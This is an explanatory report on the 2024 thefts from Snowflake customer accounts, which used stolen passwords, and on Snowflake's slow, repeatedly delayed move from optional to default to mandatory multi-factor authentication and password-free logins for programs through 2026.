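# Snowflake's move to mandatory multi-factor authentication and safer default settings after the 2024 thefts

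## The 2024 thefts and the login settings that allowed them

Snowflake is an American cloud data company founded in San Mateo, California, in 2012. Businesses pay to store and analyse large collections of data on its platform, which runs in the data centres of bigger cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. In the spring of 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to log in to many Snowflake customers' accounts, which required only a password. They copied the data and demanded money to keep it private.

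Before the thefts, Snowflake offered multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from an app, but customers had to turn it on themselves. After the thefts, the company turned MFA on by default, though customers could still turn it off, and then began making it mandatory. In December 2024 it announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025. The episode is a good test of whether a platform's default settings protect data more than the security settings and habits left to each customer. The same question arises for AI companies that keep model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in the cloud.

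### What an account holds and how people log in

Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* describes Snowflake as a data warehouse, where a company brings together records from its various systems so that analysts can query them together. This makes a single account unusually valuable to a thief. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*, the data stolen in 2024 included call and text histories, banking and payroll records, and passport, driver's licence and social security numbers. Much of this data was about the customers of Snowflake's customers.

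A person usually reaches a Snowflake account through Snowsight, the company's web interface, or through a command-line tool or outside program. In the simplest setup, the user goes to the account's web address and enters a username and password. If these are correct, the session opens and the user can read whatever their permissions allow. Anyone else who has the address, username and password can log in the same way and read the same data.

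MFA requires the user to supply something besides the password, such as a code from a phone app or a passkey (a cryptographic key held on the user's own device). A thief who has only the password is stopped at this second step. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Breach Debrief* cites an estimate by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that MFA makes an attack 99% less likely to hit a user, but notes that MFA is not infallible. The estimate is for MFA in general, not for Snowflake accounts specifically.

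With single sign-on (SSO), Snowflake hands the login over to the customer's own identity system, often one bought from a specialist such as Okta. That system checks the user's identity, asks for a second factor if the customer's rules require one, and sends Snowflake a confirmation. SSO is therefore only as strong as those rules. Security teams like it because one set of rules covers many applications. But if a user also keeps a separate Snowflake password, logging in with it bypasses SSO.

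### How stolen passwords became ordinary logins

Most of the passwords came from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and session data from an infected computer and sends them to whoever controls the malware. Criminals collect this data in files called logs and trade them. Someone who wants to get into a particular service can search logs collected by others for that service's login page, without infecting any computers themselves.

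According to *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (Krebs, 2024), hackers learned at the end of 2023 that many large companies had put huge volumes of customer data in Snowflake accounts protected by little more than a username and password. They then searched criminal markets for Snowflake logins. On this account, the weak login setting attracted the thieves to the platform. This matters for the choice of defaults because a weak setting shared by many customers can make all of them targets at once.

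Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated for Snowflake and named the group UNC5537. iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* reports that Mandiant thought the group had probably built its list of logins from several sources of infostealer logs, and traced the infections mainly to computers that Snowflake did not own. Some of the infected machines belonged to contractors, according to Mandiant's findings in The Stack, so a customer could have had a working password stolen even if none of its own computers were infected.

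TechCrunch found more than 500 Snowflake logins on one criminal forum. ITPro's *With hundreds of Snowflake credentials published on the dark web* reports that they included usernames, passwords, email addresses and the web addresses of the matching login pages, which is all an attacker needs to get into an account without a second factor.

The thieves used stolen credentials to log in through Snowflake's normal web interface and command-line tool, according to Cybersecurity Help's *UNC5537 hackers target Snowflake customers for data theft and extortion* (2024). They also had a custom tool, which TechTarget says Mandiant calls Frostbite. Mandiant's researchers, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), wrote that the campaign did not result from "any particularly novel or sophisticated tool, technique, or procedure". They blamed the growing trade in infostealer data and "missed opportunities to further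 secure credentials".

A login with a correct password also triggers few alarms. TechTarget reported that Snowflake said it became aware of unauthorised access on 23 May 2024, and that its investigation then found activity going back to mid-April, which gave the thieves more than five weeks before the company knew about them. They may have had longer, since the Department of Justice, citing court documents, says the conspirators were using stolen logins from February.

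By the time Mandiant published its findings on 10 June 2024, it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations. Mandiant described these as customers whose data the thieves had potentially exposed, though later accounts often treat the number as a count of victims. The U.S. Department of Justice now goes further than Mandiant did, saying that at least 165 customers were compromised. *Army soldier sentenced for spree of attacks on AT&T, Snowflake* (Kapko, 2026) lists AT&T, Ticketmaster, Santander and Advance Auto Parts among the named victims.

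Mandiant also found that at least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had "prior credential exposure", as quoted by The Stack, meaning that their login details had leaked before this campaign used them. The earliest infection behind a password the thieves used dated from November 2020, and that password still worked about three and a half years later. Mandiant found no earlier leak for the remaining fifth of the accounts, but this isn't evidence that the thieves got in another way, since the leak could have been recent or nobody had seen the log. In the cases where victims hired Mandiant directly to respond, it identified exposed credentials as the root cause.

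Connor Riley Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty on 5 August 2026 to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and a related conspiracy. His sentencing was set for 27 October. Cameron John Wagenius, a US soldier at the time of the crimes, received 70 months in prison on 25 September 2026 for hacking and extorting telecommunications companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026). Krebs ties him to thefts from Snowflake customers that did not enforce MFA in *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026).

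### The three missing controls

Mandiant found the same gaps in the affected accounts, which Cybersecurity Dive set out as follows:

- The accounts had no MFA.
- The passwords in the infostealer logs were still valid, because nobody had replaced them.
- The accounts had no network policy, a Snowflake rule that accepts or refuses connections according to the internet address they come from.

Replacing a stolen password makes the thief's copy useless. With MFA, a valid password is not enough to log in. A network policy can block a login even when the details are correct, provided the thief is connecting from somewhere the customer has not approved. Any one of these measures would probably have prevented most of the thefts.

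Of the three measures, however, MFA depends least on the customer knowing that something has gone wrong. It needs setting up once per person and then works against leaks that nobody has noticed. Passwords have to be replaced again and again, and a replacement helps only if it comes after the theft and before the thief logs in. A company that doesn't know a contractor's laptop is infected has no particular reason to replace passwords this month rather than next year. In many of the affected accounts, the passwords had gone unchanged for as long as four years, Mandiant said in a passage quoted by iTnews.

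Requiring stronger passwords would have done little to prevent the thefts. Snowflake accepted eight-character passwords at the time and raised the minimum to 14 later in 2024. Longer passwords are harder to guess, but an infostealer copies them just as easily as short ones.

Guidance on securing Snowflake also seems to have been hard for customers to find. In June 2024, after the thefts were public, a client of the security firm SpecterOps remarked that there seemed to be very little security information about Snowflake. A researcher at the firm responded with a long technical guide, *Mapping Snowflake's Access Landscape* (2024). The remark is only one client's impression, but it came from an organisation that was looking for guidance.

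### What an administrator could require before July 2024

Before July 2024, it seems that companies using Snowflake did not have a simple switch for turning on MFA, so saying that the victims "failed to turn on MFA" probably oversimplifies what happened.

Before July 2024, Snowflake users could enrol themselves in MFA, and administrators could ask them to or make it a company rule, but administrators appear to have had no account-wide policy inside Snowflake that would block users who had not enrolled. The best evidence is Snowflake's announcement of 9 July 2024, which introduced an authentication policy that requires MFA for all users in an account. Snowsight would also start prompting individual users to set up MFA, and the Trust Center, a monitoring tool that lets administrators check compliance, became generally available. The announcement did not describe the earlier settings, but they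 follow fairly directly if these features were new in July.

Snowflake did not require its customers to use MFA, and it had not yet given them a simple way to require it of their own staff. The July policy fixed only the second problem. MFA was still optional for customers, because each one had to decide whether to adopt the policy.

Customers could work around the gap by sending their people through SSO, requiring a second factor in their own identity system, and removing their Snowflake passwords. This required an identity system, a project to set it up, and someone who saw the need for it. A large company with a capable security team could do this, and some of the victims were very large companies. The first recommendation in Snowflake's joint statement with Mandiant and the security company CrowdStrike, published on 2 June 2024, was to enforce MFA on all accounts. Five weeks later, Snowflake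 announced the policy that enforces MFA directly.

Snowflake itself had left optional login protections unused. The thieves obtained a former employee's personal login details and got into demo accounts, which staff use to show the product to others. Snowflake said these accounts held no sensitive data and were not connected to its production or corporate systems. It said the login had worked because the account "was not behind Okta or Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)", unlike its corporate and production systems. Without single sign-on (SSO) or a second factor, a stolen password was enough to get in, as it was with the customers' accounts.

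One forgotten demo account is weak evidence about people in general. But its owner had worked for Snowflake, which makes it harder to blame the thefts on customers' ignorance. Snowflake had also evidently judged both protections worth having on the systems it cared most about.

### Whether the platform failed

The demo account briefly contributed to a much more serious allegation. Hudson Rock, a cybersecurity firm, alleged that a thief had used a Snowflake employee's access to reach customer data through Snowflake's internal systems. If that had been right, the customers' own settings would have mattered little. Snowflake disputed the allegation, and Hudson Rock took the post down. A later post from the firm suggested that Snowflake had threatened it with legal action, The Stack reported.

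From 30 May onwards, Snowflake maintained that it had no evidence that a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its platform was behind the thefts. On 9 July it said that CrowdStrike and Mandiant had completed their investigations and confirmed this. Both firms were working with Snowflake, so they were not independent. But there is no good reason to doubt their finding, which fits everything else known about the campaign, including the old passwords in the infostealer logs and the guilty plea to using stolen logins.

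Snowflake's critics mostly didn't dispute that the platform had worked as designed, but they thought the design was bad. ThreatDown, a security company, argued that MFA should have been mandatory instead of left to customers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, made the more general point that a design has to account for users who fail to set up a second factor. A company that holds data for thousands of organisations will always have some users like this.

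Snowflake's critics have the stronger argument about MFA, because before July 2024 even a careful administrator had to work around the product to require it. In Snowflake's defence, cloud providers usually secure the platform while customers secure their own accounts, and customers had left much of that work undone for years. A company that leaves a password unchanged from 2020 to 2024 on an account full of personal records has been careless.

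On 7 June 2024, about two weeks after it learned of the intrusions, Snowflake told customers that it was developing a plan to require them to adopt controls such as multi-factor authentication (MFA) or network policies, especially on privileged accounts.

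## From optional to default to mandatory: the schedule and its delays

Snowflake took more than two years to carry out that plan. It moved the deadline for ending password-only logins from November 2025 to August 2026, and then to October 2026.

A control is optional if it stays off until the customer turns it on, default if it stays on until the customer turns it off, and mandatory if the customer cannot turn it off. The customer is the company that holds the account, acting through its administrators. MFA is therefore still optional in this sense when an employer requires its analysts to use it but could have left it off.

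### July 2024: administrators can require MFA

The policy Snowflake announced on 9 July 2024 was optional by this definition, although the announcement's title called it "mandatory MFA". An administrator had to write an authentication policy that set MFA enrolment to "required" and attach it to the account. The administrator could extend the rule to people who signed in through SSO, or attach a looser policy to particular users. Snowflake recommended exempting service users, the login identities of programs, because an unattended program cannot answer a prompt on a phone.

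Before Snowflake let them make MFA mandatory, administrators could only keep asking people to enrol themselves, according to a chief information officer writing in iTWire's *Snowflake admins can now make MFA mandatory, thank goodness* (2024).

Users could dismiss the new Snowsight prompt to set up MFA, but it came back after three days. Reminders like this may well raise enrolment, but they don't stop a thief with the password, who can also dismiss the prompt.

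### October 2024: MFA by default in new accounts

In September 2024 Snowflake announced that it would enforce MFA by default for human users in any account created from October. It also announced that new and changed passwords would need at least 14 characters and could not match any of the user's last five. Cyber Daily's *Snowflake rolls out MFA by default alongside 14-character passwords* (2024) contrasted the new default with the July policy, which had been opt-in.

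The new default covered none of the accounts that the thieves entered in the spring of 2024, because all of them were created before it took effect. Snowflake strongly recommended that existing customers check their use of MFA, and said it was working on extending the stronger policies to them.

Even in new accounts, the default seems to have arrived later than October. Snowflake makes many changes to its product through behaviour change bundles, monthly packages that give customers time to test and adapt. A bundle goes through three states:

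- **Disabled by default.** The changes are off, but an administrator can turn the bundle on to test them.
- **Enabled by default.** The changes are on, but an administrator can turn the bundle off.
- **Generally enabled.** The changes are on, and administrators can no longer turn the bundle off.

According to Snowflake's *2024_08 Bundle (Generally Enabled)* (2024), the bundle containing the MFA change was disabled by default when it came out on 7–9 October 2024. Snowflake enabled it by default between 22 January and 13 February 2025, and made it generally enabled in the second half of March. Cybersecurity Dive reported in December 2024 that MFA had been on by default in all new accounts since October. That matches Snowflake's announcement, but the bundle's history suggests that many accounts created in late 2024 started without MFA on by default.

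Once the bundle was on, each new account came with a built-in policy that required human users with passwords to enrol in MFA. After March 2025 customers could not refuse the bundle, but they could apparently still replace the built-in policy with their own, so MFA remained a default rather than a requirement.

Customers could also avoid the MFA requirement when creating an account by marking the first administrator as a legacy service user (LEGACY_SERVICE), a type for programs that still needed a password. That administrator could connect with a password alone, though not through Snowsight. Snowflake described the type as temporary and recommended using a cryptographic key instead of a password.

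### December 2024: a date for ending password-only logins

Snowflake made its most ambitious promise in December 2024, as part of its commitment to the Secure by Design pledge, a voluntary set of security goals run by CISA. It planned three stages:

- In April 2025 it would extend the built-in policy to existing accounts that had no policy of their own. MFA would then be a default for old and new customers alike.
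- In August 2025 it would require MFA from every human user with a password, whatever policy the customer had written. MFA would then be mandatory for people.
- In November 2025 it would stop programs from logging in with a password alone, and retire the legacy service type.

The announcement included the usual legal warning that its forward-looking statements "are not commitments to deliver any product offerings". Snowflake later missed both the August and November dates.

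| When Snowflake set the dates | MFA for every human user with a password | End of passwords for programs |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| By May 2025 | March to May 2026 | June to August 2026 |
| October 2025 | August to October 2026 | August to October 2026 |

The May 2025 dates come from *Snowflake's New Authentication Requirements* (Arieli Noga, 2025), a guide from a company that sells tools to Snowflake customers. Blue Orange, a consultancy, published the same dates for programs. These dates also fit a blog post of 30 May 2025, in which Snowflake (2025) said it would require MFA in outside tools by March 2026. That sentence is in the copy on Snowflake's Korean site but not in the main English version, which refers readers to the documentation for dates.

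Snowflake originally planned to require a second factor from all human users in August 2025, but its final schedule gave some of them until October 2026, a delay of up to 14 months. The delay for programs was 11 months.

### Why the dates moved

Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* says the company revised the schedule in October 2025 because customers found the original milestones complicated to meet. Snowflake merged five steps into three and described the change as moving the final date from August to October 2026. That was accurate for programs, but human users had been due to finish by May 2026, so they got five more months.

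Customers had real difficulties. When Snowflake made its promise in December 2024, it did not yet offer built-in support for passkeys or ordinary authenticator apps, such as Microsoft's and Google's. It released both for general use on 30 May 2025, after interviewing more than 100 customers about the obstacles they faced.

According to Snowflake (2025), customers wanted to use the MFA methods that their companies had already approved. The new methods met this need, although a Snowflake passkey works only as a second factor, after the username and password. Customers also needed a way to connect business intelligence (BI) tools, which turn data into charts and reports, because some accepted only a username and password. For these tools, Snowflake offered access tokens, which are secret strings used in place of a password. By October 2025, it had also added one-time passcodes for emergency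 logins.

Under the December 2024 plan, Snowflake would have started pushing existing customers into MFA in April 2025, about a month before many of them could use their usual authenticator app. That justifies a delay of a few months, but is a weaker reason for delaying the requirement for human users until autumn 2026, well over a year after the new methods became available. The outside tools are a better explanation, because customers cannot add MFA support to somebody else's software. But Snowflake could have kept an earlier date for everything except those tools, and to some extent it did this by starting with Snowsight.

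### How Snowflake withdrew and replaced the Snowsight rule

Snowflake first put the Snowsight rule, which required human users who logged in with a password to use a second factor, in a bundle called 2025_04. In June 2025, it planned to enable the bundle by default in July and generally in August (Snowflake, *2025_04 Bundle (Preview)*, 2025).

On 18 July Snowflake disabled the rule requiring multi-factor authentication on Snowsight login. In *Mandatory multi-factor authentication on Snowsight login (Temporarily disabled)*, it told customers to expect the rule back before the 2025_04 bundle was enabled by default. The change log in Snowflake's *2025_04 Bundle* (2025) shows that the company restored the rule on 5 August, the same week it enabled the bundle by default, and postponed it again on 7 August. The bundle became generally enabled in September without the rule.

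Snowflake did not explain the withdrawal in its change log. On 21 July it had also postponed a related change to an older MFA setting, so there may have been a technical problem with authentication policies, but this is a guess.

Snowflake reintroduced the rule in a different form in September, as part of a later bundle, 2025_06. Until then, an administrator writing an authentication policy could set MFA enrolment to "optional" or "required". According to Snowflake's *Multi-factor authentication*, the company removed the "optional" value and converted every policy that used it into one that requires MFA for password logins to Snowsight. Customers could also choose stricter values that required MFA for password logins through every tool, or for SSO logins as well.

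### The three milestones

**Snowsight, September 2025 to January 2026.** Snowflake released the new bundle on 8–10 September 2025, disabled by default. According to Snowflake's *2025_06 Bundle* (2025), the company enabled it by default on 13–15 October and generally on 19–23 January 2026. From then on, any human user who opened Snowsight with a password had to use MFA.

MFA was not mandatory outside Snowsight. A person who had enrolled in MFA through Snowsight could still connect from a BI tool with only a password, unless the customer chose to require more. This gap was serious because the 2024 thieves had used Snowflake's command-line tool as well as its web interface. Legacy service users were also exempt and, according to Snowflake's schedule, could still open Snowsight with a password, although Snowflake had said in December 2024 that it would block them from Snowsight in April 2025.

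**New users, May to July 2026.** Snowflake moved accounts over in turn during these three months instead of using a bundle, and it notified each customer of its date. After that date, newly created human users with passwords needed a second factor in every tool, and administrators could no longer create legacy service users or convert existing users to that type. Existing users carried on as before.

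Keboola, whose data platform connects to Snowflake, wrote in *Snowflake Key-Pair Authentication* that it expected this change to take effect around 16 June 2026 for customers that brought their own Snowflake accounts.

**All users, August to October 2026.** Snowflake again planned to move accounts over in turn. Once an account reached its date, every human user with a password would need a second factor to sign in through any tool. Snowflake would also convert the remaining legacy service users into ordinary service users, which cannot use passwords.

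Customers could ask for more time, however. In February 2026 Snowflake released a preview of the Strong Authentication Hub, a page in Snowsight that lists the users who do not yet meet the new rules. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) describes a "Manage Extension" feature for organisations that need longer to move complex systems. According to Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub*, any administrator with permission to modify the account can use it to postpone the enforcement dates. Snowflake did not specify in either document how long an extension could last. A customer that used the feature could therefore keep password-only logins past the date Snowflake had planned to end them.

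### An analyst and a nightly job

Suppose a company opened its Snowflake account in 2022 and never wrote an authentication policy. One of its analysts uses a password to log in to Snowsight and to connect from Power BI, Microsoft's reporting tool. A program with its own password loads sales figures every night, and the company's administrator later marks the program as a legacy service user. The company leaves Snowflake's bundles on their normal schedule and never asks for an extension. It reaches the second milestone on 16 June 2026 and the third on 14 September 2026.

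| From | Analyst in Snowsight | Analyst in Power BI | Nightly job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 July 2024 | Password | Password | Password |
| 9 July 2024 | Password, with a prompt to set up MFA | Password | Password |
| Mid-October 2025 | Password and second factor | Password | Password |
| Late January 2026 | The same, and the company can no longer opt out | Password | Password |
| 16 June 2026 | Password and second factor | Password | Password |
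| 14 September 2026 | Password and second factor | Password and second factor, or another approved method | Snowflake refuses the password |

The October 2024 default doesn't affect the analyst because the account predates it, and the second milestone doesn't affect her either. But a colleague who joins in July 2026 and logs in with a password needs a second factor in Power BI from the first day, while the analyst can do without one until September.

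Suppose a thief has had the analyst's password since 2024. Once the analyst enrolls in MFA in October 2025, the thief can no longer open Snowsight, but can still connect with an outside tool and read the same data for another 11 months. The analyst's employer could have closed this gap at any time since July 2024 by writing its own policy.

The nightly job has no such halfway stage. It runs with its password on 13 September and fails after the change the next day, unless someone has given it another way to log in. It would also fail if the administrator had never set its type, because Snowflake treats a user without a type as human and would require a second factor that the job could not supply.

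### Whether Snowflake finished by October 2026

There appears to be no public confirmation that Snowflake completed the last milestone on time. Snowflake's *Unbundled behavior changes*, which lists changes the company makes outside its bundles, has entries up to 19 November 2026. None mentions the end of password-only logins, either as completed or as planned. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because the list also omits the second milestone, which Keboola described as already under way in June.

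Keboola's *Action Required* (2026) gives the clearest dates for the last milestone. For the Snowflake accounts that Keboola runs, the dates were 7, 9 and 14 September 2026, depending on the cloud provider and region. Keboola had originally told its customers to expect the change in August, but chose September to avoid the summer holidays. It warned customers with their own Snowflake accounts that their dates might be earlier or later.

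These dates were set in advance for one company's accounts. They suggest that Snowflake was well into the rollout by mid-September, but they do not show whether it had finished by 31 October. Some accounts may still accept a password alone, because customers could take an extension and Snowflake does not seem to have published how many did.

If Snowflake did finish on 31 October 2026, password-only access continued for 873 days, or nearly 29 months, after Mandiant's report of 10 June 2024. For the last of the accounts that Keboola runs, the planned date is 826 days after the report. If Snowflake had kept its original promise to finish by the end of November 2025, the figure would have been 538 days, or a little under 18 months.

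### What stays exempt and what Snowflake delegates

Some password-only logins remain even where the rollout is complete, because Snowflake left several kinds of account and service out of it:

- **Trial accounts.** If a trial turns into a paid account, the built-in MFA policy then applies.
- **Reader accounts.** Snowflake customers use these to share data with outsiders who have no Snowflake account of their own.
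- **Snowflake Postgres.** This is a hosted database service. The exemption is in the Chinese edition of the schedule, Snowflake's *为单因素密码登录的弃用做好计划*.
- **Open Catalog accounts.** Arieli Noga lists these, which belong to a separate service for cataloguing data, as exempt.

Reader accounts are probably the most important of these, since they exist to give people outside the company access to its data. How much a thief could take depends on how much the customer has chosen to share.

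Snowflake delegates SSO logins to the customer, and the new rules do not require a second factor for them. If the customer's identity system requires only a password, a person can still reach Snowflake with a password alone, even after the final milestone. Customers can choose to require Snowflake's own MFA for SSO users too.

Many people who use SSO also have an old Snowflake password that they have forgotten about. Snowflake warns that if nobody has set up MFA for that password, a thief who obtains it could sign in and enrol their own device as the second factor. A dormant user with a password and no MFA could be vulnerable in the same way. The hub lists both kinds of user, but the administrator still has to remove the passwords or get the real users to enrol before a thief does.

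## Replacing passwords for programs that log in

When a program runs unattended, nobody is there to answer an MFA prompt. Storing the code-generating secret next to the password would let the program supply both, but anyone who broke into that machine could copy both, so the second factor would add little protection.

Snowflake exempted programs from MFA and set out to stop them from using passwords. It told customers to switch their programs to a stronger login method that needs no human interaction. The main choices are key pairs, OAuth, programmatic access tokens and workload identity federation. All are better than a password, but with most of them the program still holds something that a thief could copy and use.

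### The TYPE setting

A correct password looks the same whether a person or a program sends it, so Snowflake relies on the customer's administrators to label each user through a setting called TYPE. The table uses the definitions in Snowflake's *CREATE USER* and the rules in its *Best practices for migration from single-factor authentication*.

| TYPE | Meant for | Password login | Second factor |
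|---|---|---|---|
| PERSON | People | Allowed | Required with a password, once the schedule reaches the tool in use |
| SERVICE | Programs | Refused, as is SSO | Not required |
| LEGACY_SERVICE | Programs that still need a password | Allowed until the final milestone | Not required |

Snowflake had always treated a user without a type as a person. Snowflake's *User types* describes a 2025 bundle that began setting the type of these users to PERSON automatically. This default is safer because, once the rollout is complete, a user whose type nobody has set cannot keep logging in with only a password.

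A program registered as a person can no longer log in once its password login requires a second factor, unless it switches to a key pair or a token. Keboola warned its customers against converting a program's user from LEGACY_SERVICE to PERSON, which keeps the password but adds a prompt that the program cannot answer.

A person registered as SERVICE can't log in with a password or SSO, which is inconvenient but safe. Registering a person as LEGACY_SERVICE is much worse, because that person can then log in with only a password. People were probably given this type by accident. Keboola's DWH Manager, a tool that creates Snowflake users, made them LEGACY_SERVICE by default, and in 2026 Keboola told customers to change the type to PERSON for human users and set up MFA as soon as possible.

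### Key pairs

A key pair consists of a private key and a matching public key. The customer generates both, keeps the private key where the program runs, and registers the public key with Snowflake. To log in, the program signs a short message with the private key, and Snowflake checks the signature with the public key. Snowflake stores only the public key, according to its *ALTER USER … ADD KEY PAIR*, so a thief who copied Snowflake's records could not use them to log in.

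A thief also gains little by intercepting the signed message, since Snowflake's *Key Pair Authentication* lists an error for messages that arrive more than 60 seconds after the program created them. The private key is more useful to a thief, and it usually sits in a file. Snowflake's *Key-pair authentication and key-pair rotation* makes the customer responsible for securing that file. The customer can encrypt it with a passphrase, but an unattended program needs the passphrase too, so the passphrase has to be kept where the program can read it.

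A thief who copies a usable private key can log in from another computer, and by default the key never expires. In July 2026 Snowflake introduced named key pairs, which can optionally be given an expiry date and limited to one role, meaning one set of permissions (Snowflake, *Named key pair management for users*, 2026). Snowflake still accepts the older way of registering a key, which supports neither limit.

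Replacing keys is up to the customer. The security company Tenable recommends doing it at least every 180 days (*1.7 Ensure authentication key pairs are rotated every 180 days*). When a customer replaces a named key, Snowflake accepts the old one for another 24 hours by default, which gives the customer time to update the program.

The 2024 thieves used a password stolen in 2020, and a private key stolen then could have worked for just as long if nobody had replaced it. Snowflake classes both key pairs and passwords as static credentials and advises customers to move away from them where possible. Key pairs are still better than passwords because they are practically impossible to guess and nobody types one into a fake login page.

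Some vendors hold their customers' private keys. Keboola's customers paste their private keys into its settings. Select Star, which makes a data catalogue, generates the key pair, keeps the private key and gives the customer only the public one, according to Select Star's *key pair rotation*. A break-in at a vendor like this could expose many Snowflake accounts at once, as stolen access tokens did in the Anodot theft of 2026.

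### OAuth

OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to data without giving it a password. The program identifies itself to an authorisation server, which may belong to the customer's identity system. The server issues an access token, which the program presents to Snowflake. Snowflake recommends OAuth for service users because these tokens are short-lived, though their exact lifetime depends on the server's settings.

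A thief who copies an access token can use it elsewhere until it expires. But the program also needs a way to get its next token, so it usually holds a longer-lasting credential. This may be a client secret, which is in effect the program's password for the authorisation server, or a refresh token, which the program exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who copies either credential may be able to keep getting new access tokens until somebody cancels that credential.

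OAuth often moves the long-lived secret to the identity system without getting rid of it. This is still useful because a company can cancel a program's access in one place and may monitor that system more closely than Snowflake. But Snowflake's *Workload identity federation* acknowledges that OAuth can take more effort to set up than the newer method it describes.

### Programmatic access tokens

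Snowflake offered programmatic access tokens for outside tools that accept only a username and password. It launched them on 30 April 2025, according to Snowflake's *Programmatic access tokens* (2025). A user creates a token in Snowsight or with a command, and Snowflake displays it only once. The user then pastes it into a tool such as Tableau or Power BI in place of the password, and the tool needs no changes.

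Snowflake's *Using programmatic access tokens for authentication* sets out the defaults:

- A token expires after 15 days unless its creator chooses another period.
- The longest period is 365 days. An administrator can lower this limit, and existing tokens that exceed the new limit then stop working.
- A person's token can use all of that person's roles unless its creator restricts it to one. A service user's token needs to have a single role.

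The role restriction limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. If a nightly job's role only allows it to load sales figures, a thief with its token cannot read the payroll. The restriction was mandatory for service users until 19 November 2025, when Snowflake made it a default that customers can lift by changing an authentication policy, according to Snowflake's *Programmatic access tokens* (2025). Some jobs need several roles, but a customer can now also give a program a broad token because it is easier.

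With the 15-day default, a nightly job would fail about every two weeks unless somebody replaced the token, so administrators have a good reason to choose a full year. Even then, a stolen token stops working within a year. This limit is probably the clearest security advantage of tokens over key pairs, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to replace the credential.

A copied token works like a copied password until it expires, although by default a network policy must also cover the user. This is true of tokens used by people as well as by programs. An analyst who connects Power BI with a token supplies only the token, without a code from a phone, even after MFA has become mandatory for password logins. Tokens can also be hard to track because, according to Snowflake, an administrator can list one user's tokens but not all the tokens in an account.

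### Workload identity federation

Snowflake's preferred method for service users is workload identity federation, which uses the identity that a cloud provider has already given to a program. Snowflake (2025) promotes it as a way to go "secretless". It works as follows:

1. The customer assigns an identity to the program or its machine through a provider such as Amazon Web Services.
2. An administrator creates a Snowflake service user tied to that identity.
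3. When the program logs in, it gets a short-lived proof of its identity from the provider, called an attestation.
4. Snowflake's connecting software, known as a driver, sends the attestation to Snowflake, which checks it and opens the session.

CData's *ADO.NET Provider for Snowflake* describes how a program running on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud can log in using temporary credentials from the machine's metadata service. The customer doesn't have to save a Snowflake password, key or token in the program's files, so a thief who copies those files can't use them to log in.

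A thief who controls the running machine could still request attestations as the program does. A copied attestation might also work from another machine, but only briefly. Snowflake says attestations from one identity system typically last five minutes, and its examples for another set a two-hour lifetime.

With some identity systems, an attestation names Snowflake in general as its recipient unless the customer specifies an account. Snowflake warns that this can allow someone to reuse the attestation in another account, and recommends that customers name their own account.

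Workload identity federation is the best of the four methods where it is available. The program has to run somewhere that can issue attestations, and its driver has to be recent enough to send them. Third-party products also need to support it, and in September 2025 Snowflake was still encouraging customers to ask the makers of their reporting and data-loading tools to add that support.

The table compares the methods with a password, leaving aside any network policy.

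| Method | Secret | Where it sits | How long it lasts | Can a thief use a copy elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The password | In the program's settings | Until someone changes it, unless the customer sets an expiry | Yes |
| Key pair | Private key | In a file on the customer's machine, or with a vendor | No expiry by default | Yes |
| OAuth | Access token, usually with a client secret or refresh token | With the program | Short for the access token, longer for the others | Yes, until it expires or someone cancels it |
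| Programmatic access token | The token | With the program, often in a password field | 15 days by default, 365 at most | Yes, until it expires or someone cancels it |
| Workload identity federation | A temporary attestation, with no stored Snowflake secret | With the program during login | Five minutes to two hours in Snowflake's examples | Possibly, until it expires |

### The cost of moving

Changing one program's login can take minutes, but finding every program that needs the change is harder. A company may have scripts, reports and outside products that connect to Snowflake with passwords somebody entered years ago, and if it misses one, a nightly job stops working.

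Keboola told its customers that some of the affected connections were easy to miss, and warned that it could not migrate any it could not see. On its shared service, Keboola had already stopped people from logging in directly to their workspaces, which are working areas inside Snowflake, but its own software still connected to them. A workspace that nobody had opened for months could still be supplying data to an important process.

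Customers also had to wait for their vendors to support alternatives to passwords. Catalyst, a software company whose product reads data from Snowflake, announced support for key pairs on 14 October 2025 in its *Release Notes* (2025). Snowflake had originally planned to block programs from using passwords in November, which would have given Catalyst's customers a few weeks to switch, even if they were otherwise well prepared.

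The Strong Authentication Hub lists legacy service users and anyone who has logged in through a particular application with only a password in the past 90 days, which makes them easier to find. It also gives instructions for fixing each problem. The hub was due to reach all accounts by 20 February 2026, according to Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026).

Because of the 90-day window, a program that runs once a year and has the PERSON type might appear among the inactive users, and an administrator could mistake it for an old account to delete. The hub's results also come from periodic scans, so a user may stay on the list for a while after somebody fixes the problem.

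### Whether the cost justified the delays

Writing about the hub in March 2026, Snowflake said that enforcing MFA "may not be as simple as flipping a switch" for large accounts. This is a fair point, since cutting off a hospital's or a bank's data feeds would also do harm. Under the original plan, customers would have had about seven months with programmatic access tokens and only about three with workload identity federation, which became generally available on 14 August 2025, according to Snowflake's *Workload identity federation (General availability)* (2025).

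But customers did not need to wait for the best method. Key pairs were available when Snowflake made its promise in December 2024, and from April 2025 customers could use tokens in most tools that took a password. By early 2025, well before the hub, Snowflake also offered scanners that listed people without MFA and service users with passwords. The hub made that information easier to use, but it came three months after the original deadline, so it is a poor excuse for missing that deadline.

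The delay also allowed the number of password logins to grow. Keboola had planned to stop customers from creating workspaces with password logins in November 2025, but postponed this to the first quarter of 2026 because Snowflake had postponed its own change, according to Keboola's *Snowflake Workspaces Access Changes*. Keboola made the change on 2 April 2026, 16 months after Snowflake's promise. Other vendors may well have reasoned the same way, since there was little point in hurrying customers once Snowflake had moved its deadline.

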